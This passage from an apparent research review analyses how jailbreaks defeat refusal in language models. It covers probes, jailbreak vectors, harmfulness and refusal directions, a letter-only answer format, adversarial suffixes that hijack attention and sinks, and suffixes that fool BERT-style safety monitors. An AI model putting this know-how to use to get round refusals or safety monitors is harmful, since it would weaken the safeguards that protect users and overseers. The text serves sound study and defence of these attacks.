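Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained probes to predict whether each attack would succeed, using only the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers.

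They compared a linear probe, a small MLP probe and a small transformer probe. The linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's components, so it can only detect a signal that lies along one direction. The MLP and transformer probes can detect more complicated patterns.

When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes reached more than 80% accuracy on both Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% on Qwen and Gemma. Half of the prompts in these sets were successful, so guessing would give 50%.

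The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Accuracy on the unseen attack was often worse than chance, and the mean was typically under 70%. Few probes exceeded 80%, and both linear and non-linear probes generalized poorly. The exception was Ministral, where accuracy was consistently higher. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, but they acknowledge that universal features might exist that their probes couldn't find.

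Few jailbreak attempts succeeded, which limits what these tests can show. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked 14% of the time, or on about 42 of the 300 requests, and half of the 35 methods worked 2% of the time or less. Some of the below-chance scores may be noise.

The definition of failure also matters, because the judge counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply fulfilled the harmful request. Failures therefore include vague and incoherent replies as well as refusals. A persona might fail because the model refuses, and a misspelled request because the model can't read it. A probe trained on one kind of failure could easily miss the other, even if both attacks suppress refusal in the same way when they work. This might also explain the result for Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. If few of its failures were refusals, success would depend mostly on whether the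 model could give a competent answer, which may look similar across attacks.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide changes to the activations. Changes guided by the MLP probe affected compliance more strongly and reliably than those guided by the linear probe. This is evidence that the features the probes found affect behaviour and are not fully linear. But they made these changes on 100 harmful requests without jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show that different attacks depend on different features.

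### Separate regions in Llama 3.1

More recent evidence that jailbreaks differ comes from *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence. The paper plots seven families of jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B, including personas, ciphers, translations, nested scenarios and GCG. The families are spread over several regions of the plots, and some overlap with each other or with harmless prompts.

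Dang and colleagues call these plots qualitative and say they can't settle whether a shared safety direction exists. That caution is justified, because each plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two or three. The points also represent something different from Ball and colleagues' vectors. Dang and colleagues took the update that layer 12 adds to the residual stream and averaged it over up to eight steps at the start of the reply, without subtracting the update for the same request without its jailbreak. A translated prompt and an English persona would probably land in different places on such a plot even if they suppressed refusal identically, because the texts are so different.

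The paper's comparison of defences is more informative. One rival method, Jailbreak Antidote, steers the model's activations with a sparse safety vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, it blocked a larger share of attacks in all seven families, but the gains varied widely. The share blocked rose from 30% to 100% for one automated attack but only from 22% to 44% for translated requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 0% to 72% for ciphers but stayed at 3% for nested scenarios. In Gemma 2 9B, the method had no effect on ciphers or translations.

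These results fit the idea that jailbreaks share a component that matters more for some attacks than for others. They also cover ciphers, a kind of attack that Ball and colleagues mostly left out. But Dang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and a different strength or layer might have given better results.

### A common cause or a common way back to refusal?

The two main studies made different comparisons, so their findings can both be true. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If every jailbreak shifts the activations by the same amount, that shift is present in both successes and failures, so a probe can't use it to distinguish them. Whether a prompt succeeds may then depend on how strongly the model would have refused the plain request, or on features specific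 to the attack.

The size of the shift may also be related to whether a jailbreak succeeds. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) examined three models that take both images and text. In the middle and deep layers, the shift was larger for inputs that jailbroke the models than for inputs they refused, and it was near zero for benign inputs.

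When one jailbreak's vector stops another jailbreak in the transfer test, the two may still have different causes. Suppose a made-up model computes a harm signal and a separate pull towards complying, and refuses when the harm signal minus the pull is above 2. Jailbreak A lowers the harm signal by 3, and jailbreak B raises the pull by 3.

| Case | Harm | Pull | Harm − pull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
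| Harmful request | 4 | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| With jailbreak A | 1 | 0 | 1 | Answers |
| With jailbreak B | 4 | 3 | 1 | Answers |
| With jailbreak B, A's vector subtracted | 7 | 3 | 4 | Refuses |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Harmless request, A's vector subtracted | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |

The two jailbreaks have nothing in common here, and their vectors have a cosine of zero. Subtracting A's vector still defeats B, because it raises the harm signal enough to outweigh B's pull. The model's refusal of the harmless request would reveal the problem, but the usual control wouldn't, because a random vector of the same length would usually do much less.

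An intervention can stop many kinds of jailbreak just by pushing the model towards refusal, whatever made each jailbreak work. One of Dang and colleagues' experiments illustrates this. Their defence, TERM, doesn't use a jailbreak vector. It monitors how widely the model spreads its attention and weakens or reverses one layer's updates when the spread grows relative to a baseline taken from the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, this increased the average share of attacks blocked from 38% to 97%. Without the baseline, TERM still blocked 94%, but the model failed to answer 78% of the harmless prompts.

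Arditi and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility for jailbreak vectors. If adding one direction can restore refusal, subtracting any vector that points partly the opposite way will tend to restore it too. A vector built from prompts that often bypass refusal probably points partly that way.

The cosines are evidence against the extreme case in the table, since real jailbreak vectors overlap. When Ball and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along a harmfulness direction, the vectors stopped fewer jailbreaks in most models. This links the reversal to a component many of the vectors share. But A's vector in the table would also stop working without its harm component, even though jailbreak B does not change the harm signal.

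There is good evidence that different jailbreaks shift activations in overlapping ways and that the same intervention can restore refusal for many of them. There is weaker evidence that the overlap caused each jailbreak to succeed. A stricter test would measure the shared component in the activations for each jailbroken prompt, reset it to its value for the same request without the jailbreak, and change nothing else. If this restored refusal for every type of jailbreak, and the model still answered harmless requests, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

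## Does the model still recognise harm when a jailbreak succeeds?

A successful jailbreak could have two explanations. It may change how the model represents the request, so that something harmful looks harmless, or the model may still represent the request as harmful without this triggering a refusal. The reply is the same either way, so refusal rates can't distinguish them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that they also call for different fixes. A model that doesn't recognise the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that does needs a repair to whatever turns that recognition into a refusal.

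Testing the two accounts requires both the refusal direction and a harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them. Both accounts predict that a jailbreak lowers the refusal signal, but they differ on whether it also lowers the harmfulness signal.

| Case | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | High | High |
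| Harmless request, answered | Low | Low |
| Successful jailbreak, first account | Low | Low |
| Successful jailbreak, second account | High | Low |

The accounts also predict different effects from restoring the harmfulness signal to its usual level. This should bring back the refusal if the jailbreak hides the harm, but it should have no effect if the signal never fell.

### Jailbreaks that lower the harmfulness signal

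Ball and colleagues found support for the first account. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one in mostly the same words. For example, a question about building a bomb became one about building a house. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction.

In Vicuna 13B, a plain harmful request became much more similar to this direction towards the end of the instruction. The similarity at that point was lower for every type of jailbreak plotted. The other models showed the same pattern, but the difference was much smaller in MPT 7B.

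Jailbreaks that caused a larger drop in harmfulness did not consistently work more often. Prompts that hide the request among unrelated tasks tended to lower harmfulness the most, yet the poetry version worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. An evil persona lowered it less in Qwen1.5 14B but worked 96% of the time. The researchers measured the drop only on successful jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether failed attempts lower harmfulness less.

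Ball and colleagues accept that some jailbreaks may work differently, in line with the second account. They suggest that the model may recognise the harm without triggering a refusal, or that the goal of following instructions may outweigh a fairly strong harm signal.

### Taking harmfulness out of the jailbreak vectors

Subtracting one type's jailbreak vector stops many other types of jailbreak. In every model but MPT, these vectors also point partly away from the harmfulness direction. To see how much of their effect comes from that part, Ball and colleagues removed it. For a jailbreak vector v and a harmfulness vector h, the residual vector is

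r = v − (v·h / |h|²) h

For example, if h is (3, 0) and v is (−2, 2), r is (0, 2). The researchers then repeated the steering experiment, subtracting residual vectors from the activations of jailbreaks that had worked.

| Model | Success after subtracting full vectors | After subtracting residual vectors | After subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
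| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% as published; probably 18.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1% | 35.4% | 57.2% |

The published summary gives Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B identical residual figures, including the standard deviation. The paper's detailed results support the figure only for Llama 3.2 3B, whose three residual vectors left 18.9%, 40% and 47.2% of jailbreaks working. The two vectors for Llama 3 8B left 37.5% and 0%, which average 18.75%, so its published figure looks like a copying error. Even the 18.75% depends on one pairing of vector and jailbreak. The reported mean and standard deviation imply that 15 of 20 prompts still worked in that pairing and none did in the others.

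In most of the models, the vectors were much less effective without the harmfulness component. These residual vectors still stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector on average, but their effects varied widely. In Vicuna 13B, the residual vector for one style restriction left only 10% of jailbreaks working, while the one for a prompt with worked examples left 71%, slightly more than the random vector did. The residual vectors were nearly as similar to each other as the originals, so the jailbreaks must share something besides lower harmfulness.

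MPT's vectors barely needed the harmfulness component, possibly because the direction didn't capture harmfulness well in that model. As a check, the researchers added the harmfulness vector while the models processed harmless questions, which should cause refusals. In the example they print for MPT, the model declined to take sides on social change but then suggested peaceful ways to advocate for it.

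Like the transfer test, this test shows what is required for the vectors to restore refusal, which may differ from what made the jailbreaks work.

### Jailbreaks that leave the signal in place

Early evidence for the second account comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues. They derived a harmfulness direction for Vicuna 13B from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, and it correctly classified more than 90% of new ones. Accuracy stayed above 90% under each of two jailbreaks, one that dictated the opening of the reply and one that added an adversarial suffix. But the model refused only 65% of harmful requests under the first jailbreak and 16% under the second.

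They also tried selectively strengthening the harm signal, depending on the signal already in the activations. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 84% and 83%, while the model still followed 96% and 92% of benign instructions. The intervention would be unlikely to work this well unless the activations still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones. But the experiment covered only one model and two jailbreaks. The harmful instructions came from a benchmark and the benign ones from user-shared conversations, so the harm direction may partly reflect differences in style.

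Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal more directly. The two usually go together, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. The researchers therefore studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last template token, both kinds of exception grouped instead by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but both kinds grouped by harmfulness in all three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) only at the last instruction token.

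They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what each direction represents. In Llama 3, for instance, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction.

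To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Adding a direction to a harmless request should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly" if the direction makes the request look harmful, but not if it only produces refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

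This is the strongest evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, but the researchers tested the two directions differently. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because adding it to the instruction alone had almost no effect. They also worded the question differently for different models, and the models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

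### Results by type of jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues then scored successful jailbreaks at the last instruction token. The score was the difference between the two cosines described earlier, averaged over all layers, and they classed a prompt as harmful if it was closer to the harmful average. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks still classed as harmful.

| Model | Adversarial suffixes | Persona and scenario templates | Persuasion |
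|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

Suffixes fit the second account in all three models. Templates fit it in the two Llama models, but Qwen2 scored almost half of them as harmless. Persuasion, which rewrites the request with arguments for answering it, gave mixed results in all three models.

Persuasion prompts may get lower harmfulness scores because rewriting can make the request itself milder, not because the models misjudge the harm. In the paper's example, a demand for a hacking strategy becomes a long passage about studying hypothetical breaches to prevent them. The classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged no more than 17.8% of the successful persuasion prompts for each model.

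The 100% scores also call for caution, especially for Llama 2. On ToxicChat, a separate test set, Llama 2's harmfulness score correctly classified 72.7% of unsafe prompts but only 35.3% of safe ones. A score that labels so many unfamiliar prompts as harmful will catch most jailbreaks. The comparison did not include harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates, which would show how much of the score comes from those additions.

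*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also supports the second account. It examines an attack that writes the first words of the model's reply. The attack reduced refusals by Qwen2.5 7B from 98% to 24%, but a probe still separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. However, while the probe flagged 97% of harmful prompts worded like one standard benchmark, it flagged only 49% of unsafe prompts with other wording.

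That attack also doesn't fit either of the two accounts as given in the first table. It only adds text after the prompt, which can't affect the activations at the request and the template, so neither the harmfulness signal nor the refusal signal drops there. Whatever prevents the refusal must happen afterwards.

Models can also fail to refuse harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) divided the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into regions. At the best layers, 99% of harmful prompts in Gemma and 100% in Llama fell in regions that contained only harmful prompts, yet the models did not refuse all of them. Clustering the prompts by wording alone put 27% in such groups, so vocabulary doesn't explain the separation.

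### A multiple-choice format that prevents refusal

A model can also answer a question it would usually refuse just because the prompt asks for a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* studied this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers made open-ended versions by removing the options and rewording questions where needed. They sampled ten replies to each open-ended question from Llama 3.1 8B and eight from Qwen3 8B, then compared these with each model's most likely answer to the multiple-choice version.

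The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused without options. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest, so the refusals didn't reflect missing knowledge.

The researchers tracked the decision through the network with a tuned lens, which converts the activation at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In Llama's multiple-choice runs, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal stayed near zero. In open-ended runs, the probability of that word rose gradually from about layer 11.

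At layer 11, the questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when they were open-ended, and 0.035 to 0.038 when they were multiple-choice. Benign prompts scored about 0.03 and plainly harmful prompts about 0.34. The multiple-choice format therefore reduced the refusal signal almost to the benign level, but even the open-ended questions had a much weaker signal than the plainly harmful prompts.

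The instruction to reply with only a letter mattered more than the answer options. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding the instruction to either the system prompt or the user's message cut the probability of the refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple-choice left the probability at 0.34 to 0.52. This resembles Wei and colleagues' competing objectives, since the model can't refuse without breaking a harmless instruction about format.

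The researchers also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal word's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. They take this as direct evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, so lowering the letters' probabilities raises those of other tokens even if nothing had been suppressing refusal. The model still chose a letter most of the time.

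The results for Qwen3 were weaker. Its cosines were all close to zero, and disabling heads did not bring back the refusal word. More importantly, the study measured only the refusal direction, which should weaken under both accounts, so it can't show whether the models still recognised the harm in the questions.

### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from directions that mix harm with refusal. Suppose a direction meant to measure harmfulness actually measures the average of harm and refusal. A plain harmful request with harm 1 and refusal 1 scores 1. If a jailbreak reduces refusal to 0 and leaves harm at 1, the score falls to 0.5. The researcher would see measured harmfulness halve even though the model represented the harm as strongly as before.

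A vector taken at the template tokens is especially likely to have this problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbroken and harmless prompts may look alike there only because the model answers both. They list an earlier version of Ball and colleagues' study among those that use the last token of the whole prompt. Ball and colleagues describe the position as the last instruction token, but they knew that the tags closing an instruction can encode refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens. Harmfulness still fell, but by less in every model except MPT, as it would if the original vector had included some refusal.

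The contrast set can mix harmfulness and refusal at any position, since the harmful examples are usually also the ones the model refuses. Ball and colleagues matched the wording of their examples, which removes differences in topic and style but not this overlap. The choice of layer may also matter. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers, whereas the jailbreak-vector experiments used middle layers.

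*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harm directions at the last instruction token in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, a prompt's position along the direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction. Many jailbreaks change that token by adding text after the request, which could shift the harmfulness score for reasons unrelated to harm. This dependence on the final token might also exaggerate the grouping that Zhao and colleagues found, but it would not easily explain why adding their direction changes a model's answer about whether a request is harmful.

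A single harmfulness direction may also be too coarse to show whether the model still recognises harm. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied much more across kinds of risk than refusal directions did. Subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence made the model call all the test requests of that kind harmless, while subtracting the average direction over all kinds of risk did so for only 52% of them. A jailbreak could therefore lower the general signal and leave a more specific one intact.

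Finally, the studies define a loss of harmfulness differently. Ball and colleagues report how far a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness signal, while Zhao and colleagues report which side of a boundary the signal ends up on. If a jailbreak lowers a request's signal from 0.6 to 0.2 and the boundary is at zero, the request shows a large drop by the first measure but still counts as harmful by the second. Adversarial suffixes lowered the signal in the first study but rarely moved it across the boundary in the second. A signal that weakens but stays above the boundary would fit both results.

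## How do unreadable suffixes prevent a refusal?

An adversarial suffix leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string after it that is usually meaningless to people. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the models' activations still represented at least 91% of prompts with successful suffixes as harmful. The suffix therefore probably interferes with a step between registering the harm and starting the reply. Most research on that step has focused on attention.

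In a chat model, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a suffix can't change the activations at the request before it. It can affect only its own tokens and the ones that follow, which are the template tokens and the reply. If the refusal signal is missing from those later tokens, either they take in less from the request or they take in something from the suffix that counteracts the signal.

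### A case study in Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix that bypasses refusal in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refuses and ran each one three times: unchanged, with the suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. The random suffixes show how much of any change comes from simply adding text. They also ran 128 harmless requests for comparison.

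At the last token of the prompt, the harmful requests without a suffix had a high cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high when a random suffix was added, but the adversarial suffix lowered it to roughly the level of harmless requests.

The researchers used direct feature attribution to find the components involved. This method projects each head's or MLP's output onto the refusal direction to measure how much it adds to the refusal signal. They chose the eight attention heads that added the most on harmful requests. These heads added much less with the adversarial suffix than with a random suffix or no suffix.

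At the last token, these heads normally attend mostly to the request, which contains the harmful content. With the adversarial suffix, they attended more to the suffix and less to the request than they did with a random suffix. Researchers call this shift attention hijacking.

Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with *Representation Engineering*, which found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, as Zhao and colleagues later argued. Yin and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that the tokens of attack templates suppress some attention heads while other heads keep the harm signal.

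The case study covers one suffix in one small model, and Arditi and colleagues say it isn't a comprehensive explanation. They only observed the heads, so they couldn't show that the shift in attention caused the drop in the refusal signal. And because they chose the heads for their role in ordinary refusals, they might have missed a head that matters only when a suffix is present.

### Diluting the request or opposing refusal

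A suffix could weaken a head's refusal signal in two ways. Each token supplies the head with a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the head gives the token, and the value is the vector that the token passes on. At the last template token, the head's output is

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

where each v is a token's value and each w is its weight. The weights are never negative and always add up to one, so when the suffix gains weight, other tokens lose some. This dilutes whatever the head takes from the request. The suffix's own values may also point away from refusal.

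Suppose that, in one attention head, the request's values have a component of 5 along the refusal direction. The values for the rest of the prompt have a component of 0 and always get an attention weight of 0.2.

| Case | Weight on request | Weight on suffix | Suffix's refusal component | Head's refusal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.8 | – | – | 4.0 |
| Random suffix | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 3.5 |
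| Suffix dilutes the request | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Suffix dilutes the request and opposes refusal | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Suffix opposes refusal with little attention | 0.7 | 0.1 | −30 | 0.5 |

Arditi and colleagues' measurements would look much the same for the third and fourth rows, because attention moves to the suffix and the head's output falls in both. In the last row, the suffix draws little attention, but its values are so large that they nearly cancel the head's refusal output. Attention weights alone are therefore not enough to measure a suffix's influence.

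The shift in attention is also not specific to suffixes. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) describes the phenomenon in its title as universal among jailbreak attacks. But any jailbreak that adds text is likely to draw some attention away from the request, whether or not it works, so it matters that Arditi and colleagues compared their suffix with random ones.

### Blocking and restoring the route

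*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) tested the idea by intervening, and at a much larger scale. It used 1,200 GCG suffixes and 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 890,000 possible combinations. Most of the work was on Gemma 2 2B, with checks on two other models.

They first used attention knockout to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed.

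That result was almost inevitable, because information from the suffix can reach the last template token only through attention. Blocking that attention at every layer should make the model begin its reply much as it would without the suffix, usually with a refusal.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers kept the route blocked but made the reply begin with agreement. Safety training tends to act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has already agreed will often go on to comply. If the suffix only had to produce an agreeable opening, supplying that opening should have made the jailbreaks work even with the route blocked. Most of them still failed. The reply's tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, but this didn't make up for what the template tokens were missing.

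The template tokens must therefore pass on something from the suffix that keeps affecting the reply after its opening words. This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that safety decisions rely heavily on the template region.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then used activation patching to copy activations at the template tokens from successful jailbreaks into runs that would otherwise have failed. This restored most of the jailbreaks. Some of this effect is also expected from the method, because the activations at the last template token determine the first word of the reply. But the model still has to compute the rest of the reply, and it usually went on to comply.

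The two interventions show that most of these jailbreaks require information to pass through the template tokens, and that the activations at those tokens are usually enough to produce a jailbreak. They don't show which information in the activations is responsible, because an activation copied from a successful run contains information from the request as well as the suffix. The activations could lack the refusal signal, or they could contain a separate signal to comply.

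### How much of the attention output comes from the suffix?

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured hijacking with a dominance score. The score is based on the vectors that each part of the prompt adds to a later token, so it reflects both attention weights and values.

For a given token and layer, let y be the total output of attention, and let c be the part of it that comes from one group of tokens, such as the suffix. The group's share is

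(c · y) / |y|²

The dot product c · y measures how much the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total. Dividing by the squared length of y makes the groups' shares add up to one. Suppose the total is (8, 4), whose squared length is 80.

| Source | Contribution | Dot product with (8, 4) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (6, 2) | 56 | 0.70 |
| Request | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.05 |
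| Remaining tokens | (2, 1) | 20 | 0.25 |
| Total | (8, 4) | 80 | 1.00 |

Here the suffix supplies 70% of what attention adds to the token, and the request 5%. A share can also be negative. If one group contributed (10, 5) and another (−2, −1), the total would again be (8, 4), but the shares would be 1.25 and −0.25.

By this measure, GCG suffixes dominated the template tokens to an unusual degree. But a high score doesn't show what the suffix contributes, because it would be just as high if the suffix filled the template tokens with information unrelated to refusal. The score also excludes what the MLPs add and what the residual stream already contained. Ben-Tov and colleagues left open the role of MLPs and which directions in activation space hijacking affects.

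### Why some suffixes work on more requests

GCG suffixes vary in how many harmful requests they work on. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix more universal if it works on more requests. They found that more universal suffixes tend to hijack more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 in Gemma 2 and 0.62 in the Qwen2.5 model they tested.

These correlations are moderate, so some suffixes must dominate attention but work on relatively few requests, and others must do the reverse. The correlations still add to the knockout result. Any suffix has to act through the template tokens, but that doesn't imply that suffixes with a larger share of the attention output would work on more requests.

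Whether a suffix works also depends on the request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict when a suffix will work beyond the cases it was made for. They found three:

- how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without a suffix
- how far the suffix pushes the activation away from that direction
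- how much the suffix changes the activation in directions orthogonal to refusal

How similar two requests were in meaning was only weakly related to whether a suffix transferred.

The first two properties fit the idea of a threshold. Suppose a model refuses when the projection onto the refusal direction is above 2, and two harmful requests start at 3 and 6. A suffix that lowers the projection by 2 brings them to 1 and 4, so the model still refuses the second request. A suffix that lowers it by 5 brings them to −2 and 1, so the model refuses neither. The affine account of refusal implies the same pattern.

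The third property is harder to explain if refusal depends on a single direction. The orthogonal changes might suppress other refusal directions, such as the independent ones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or they might just be a sign that the suffix has disrupted the model more.

The two studies suggest that a suffix with more control over the template tokens pushes them further from refusal and so works on more requests. But each study supports only part of this explanation, and the evidence is mostly correlational. A suffix could supply most of the attention output and still barely change the activations along the refusal direction.

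### Suppressing the hijacking

Ben-Tov and colleagues also weakened the hijacking while the models ran. On a test set where 60% of the attacks had succeeded, this lowered the success rate to between 9% and 24%, a relative reduction of 60% to 85%. The models lost little of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. The relative reduction is more meaningful than the final rates because the 60% starting rate depends on how the researchers built the test set.

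Suppressing the hijacking provides better evidence of a cause than the correlations do. In one respect it is also better evidence than the experiments with jailbreak vectors, because it weakens an influence that the prompt itself produced, whereas those experiments may have just pushed the models towards refusal.

However, reducing the suffix's contribution also increases the request's share of what remains, so the result doesn't show whether the suffix dilutes the request or opposes refusal. Some attacks also survived the intervention, perhaps because it was too weak or because those suffixes depend less on hijacking.

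### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

Attention sinks are one possible explanation for how a meaningless string can attract so much attention. A sink is a token that later tokens attend to far more than its meaning would justify. The first token of a text is the usual example, but punctuation and template tokens can also be sinks. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found sinks across language models, including small ones, and across many kinds of input. They also found that sinks emerge during pretraining, which happens before developers train a model to refuse anything.

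*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks. Weakening the influence of those sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening their influence increased it. The reduction is relative, so a fall of 84% would take a success rate from 50% to 8%. This is the largest reduction reported, and the typical effect may be much smaller.

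The paper attributes the effect to changes that the sink tokens cause along the refusal direction. These changes build up across layers until the residual stream is much less aligned with refusal. The change at each layer could be small. For example, if the projection started at 6 and each of 20 layers lowered it by 0.25, it would end at 1. Restoring a single layer would then barely change the outcome, even though the combined effect was large.

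This is evidence that suffixes oppose refusal as well as diluting the request. A common explanation for ordinary attention sinks is that a head has to put its attention weight somewhere, so when nothing in the text is relevant, the weight goes to a token whose value vector has little effect on the head's output. A suffix token that worked this way would mostly dilute the request, as in the third row of the earlier table. The changes along the refusal direction are closer to the fourth row.

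An experiment could separate the two effects by mixing keys and values from different runs. The researcher would keep the adversarial suffix's keys, so that the suffix still drew attention, but replace its values with those of a random suffix. If the jailbreak still worked, taking attention away from the request would be enough to prevent a refusal. If the model refused, the adversarial suffix's values would matter too.

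Sinks also have a normal function, so removing them all would probably harm the model. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, call them crucial for fluency. They also link sinks to a different failure, in which a model asked to repeat a single word produces unrelated text. An intervention against jailbreaks would need to weaken only the sinks in the suffix.

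### Does the effect begin in attention?

A suffix can affect the reply only through attention, but the effect may begin in the MLPs of earlier layers. Those MLPs help shape each suffix token's activation, from which the model computes the token's keys and values.

A second ICML 2026 paper found such an earlier stage, though in safety classifiers and not in chat models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* examined how GCG suffixes fool four classifiers from the BERT family. These are relatively small models that label a text instead of replying to it. The researchers used activation patching and attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, and found the same two-stage circuit in all four:

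1. MLPs in the early layers produce an adversarial signal at the suffix tokens.
2. Attention carries the signal to the rest of the text, by way of the suffix tokens' keys.

Suffixes from independent runs of the attack relied on the same small set of MLP neurons. The researchers worked out what those neurons respond to and used this to write readable examples, which also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times as large. This suggests that the suffixes exploit features the classifiers had already learned, rather than quirks of one string.

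The paper's findings are compatible with earlier work on attention hijacking, although the paper contrasts the two. An MLP could create the signal that makes a suffix token attract attention, and attention could then carry the effect to the rest of the prompt. Researchers would then find hijacking if they started with the attention heads, and the MLP neurons if they started with the suffix tokens.

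The same circuit may not exist in chat models. In BERT-style classifiers, every token can attend to every other token, so a suffix can change the activations at the request itself, which it can't do in a chat model. The classifiers also lack the template tokens that separate the text from the reply in a chat model, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found the critical step.

Research on ordinary sinks gives another reason to look at MLPs, because it shows that a pattern in the attention weights can depend partly on an MLP. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to the interaction of a learned query bias, the first-layer MLP's processing of position information, and structure in how the model computes keys. But models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks, which suggests that different architectures produce them in different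 ways. Suffix sinks could have a different origin again, since they occur in the middle of a prompt.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) used projected gradient descent (PGD), a different attack from GCG, to look for the attention heads through which attacks fool toxicity classifiers. The most vulnerable heads were around layer 9 of 12 in BERT, layer 6 of 12 in RoBERTa and layer 1 of 32 in Llama Guard 2. The paper attributes the shift towards earlier layers to the models' depth, but depth can't explain the difference between BERT and RoBERTa, which both have 12 layers.

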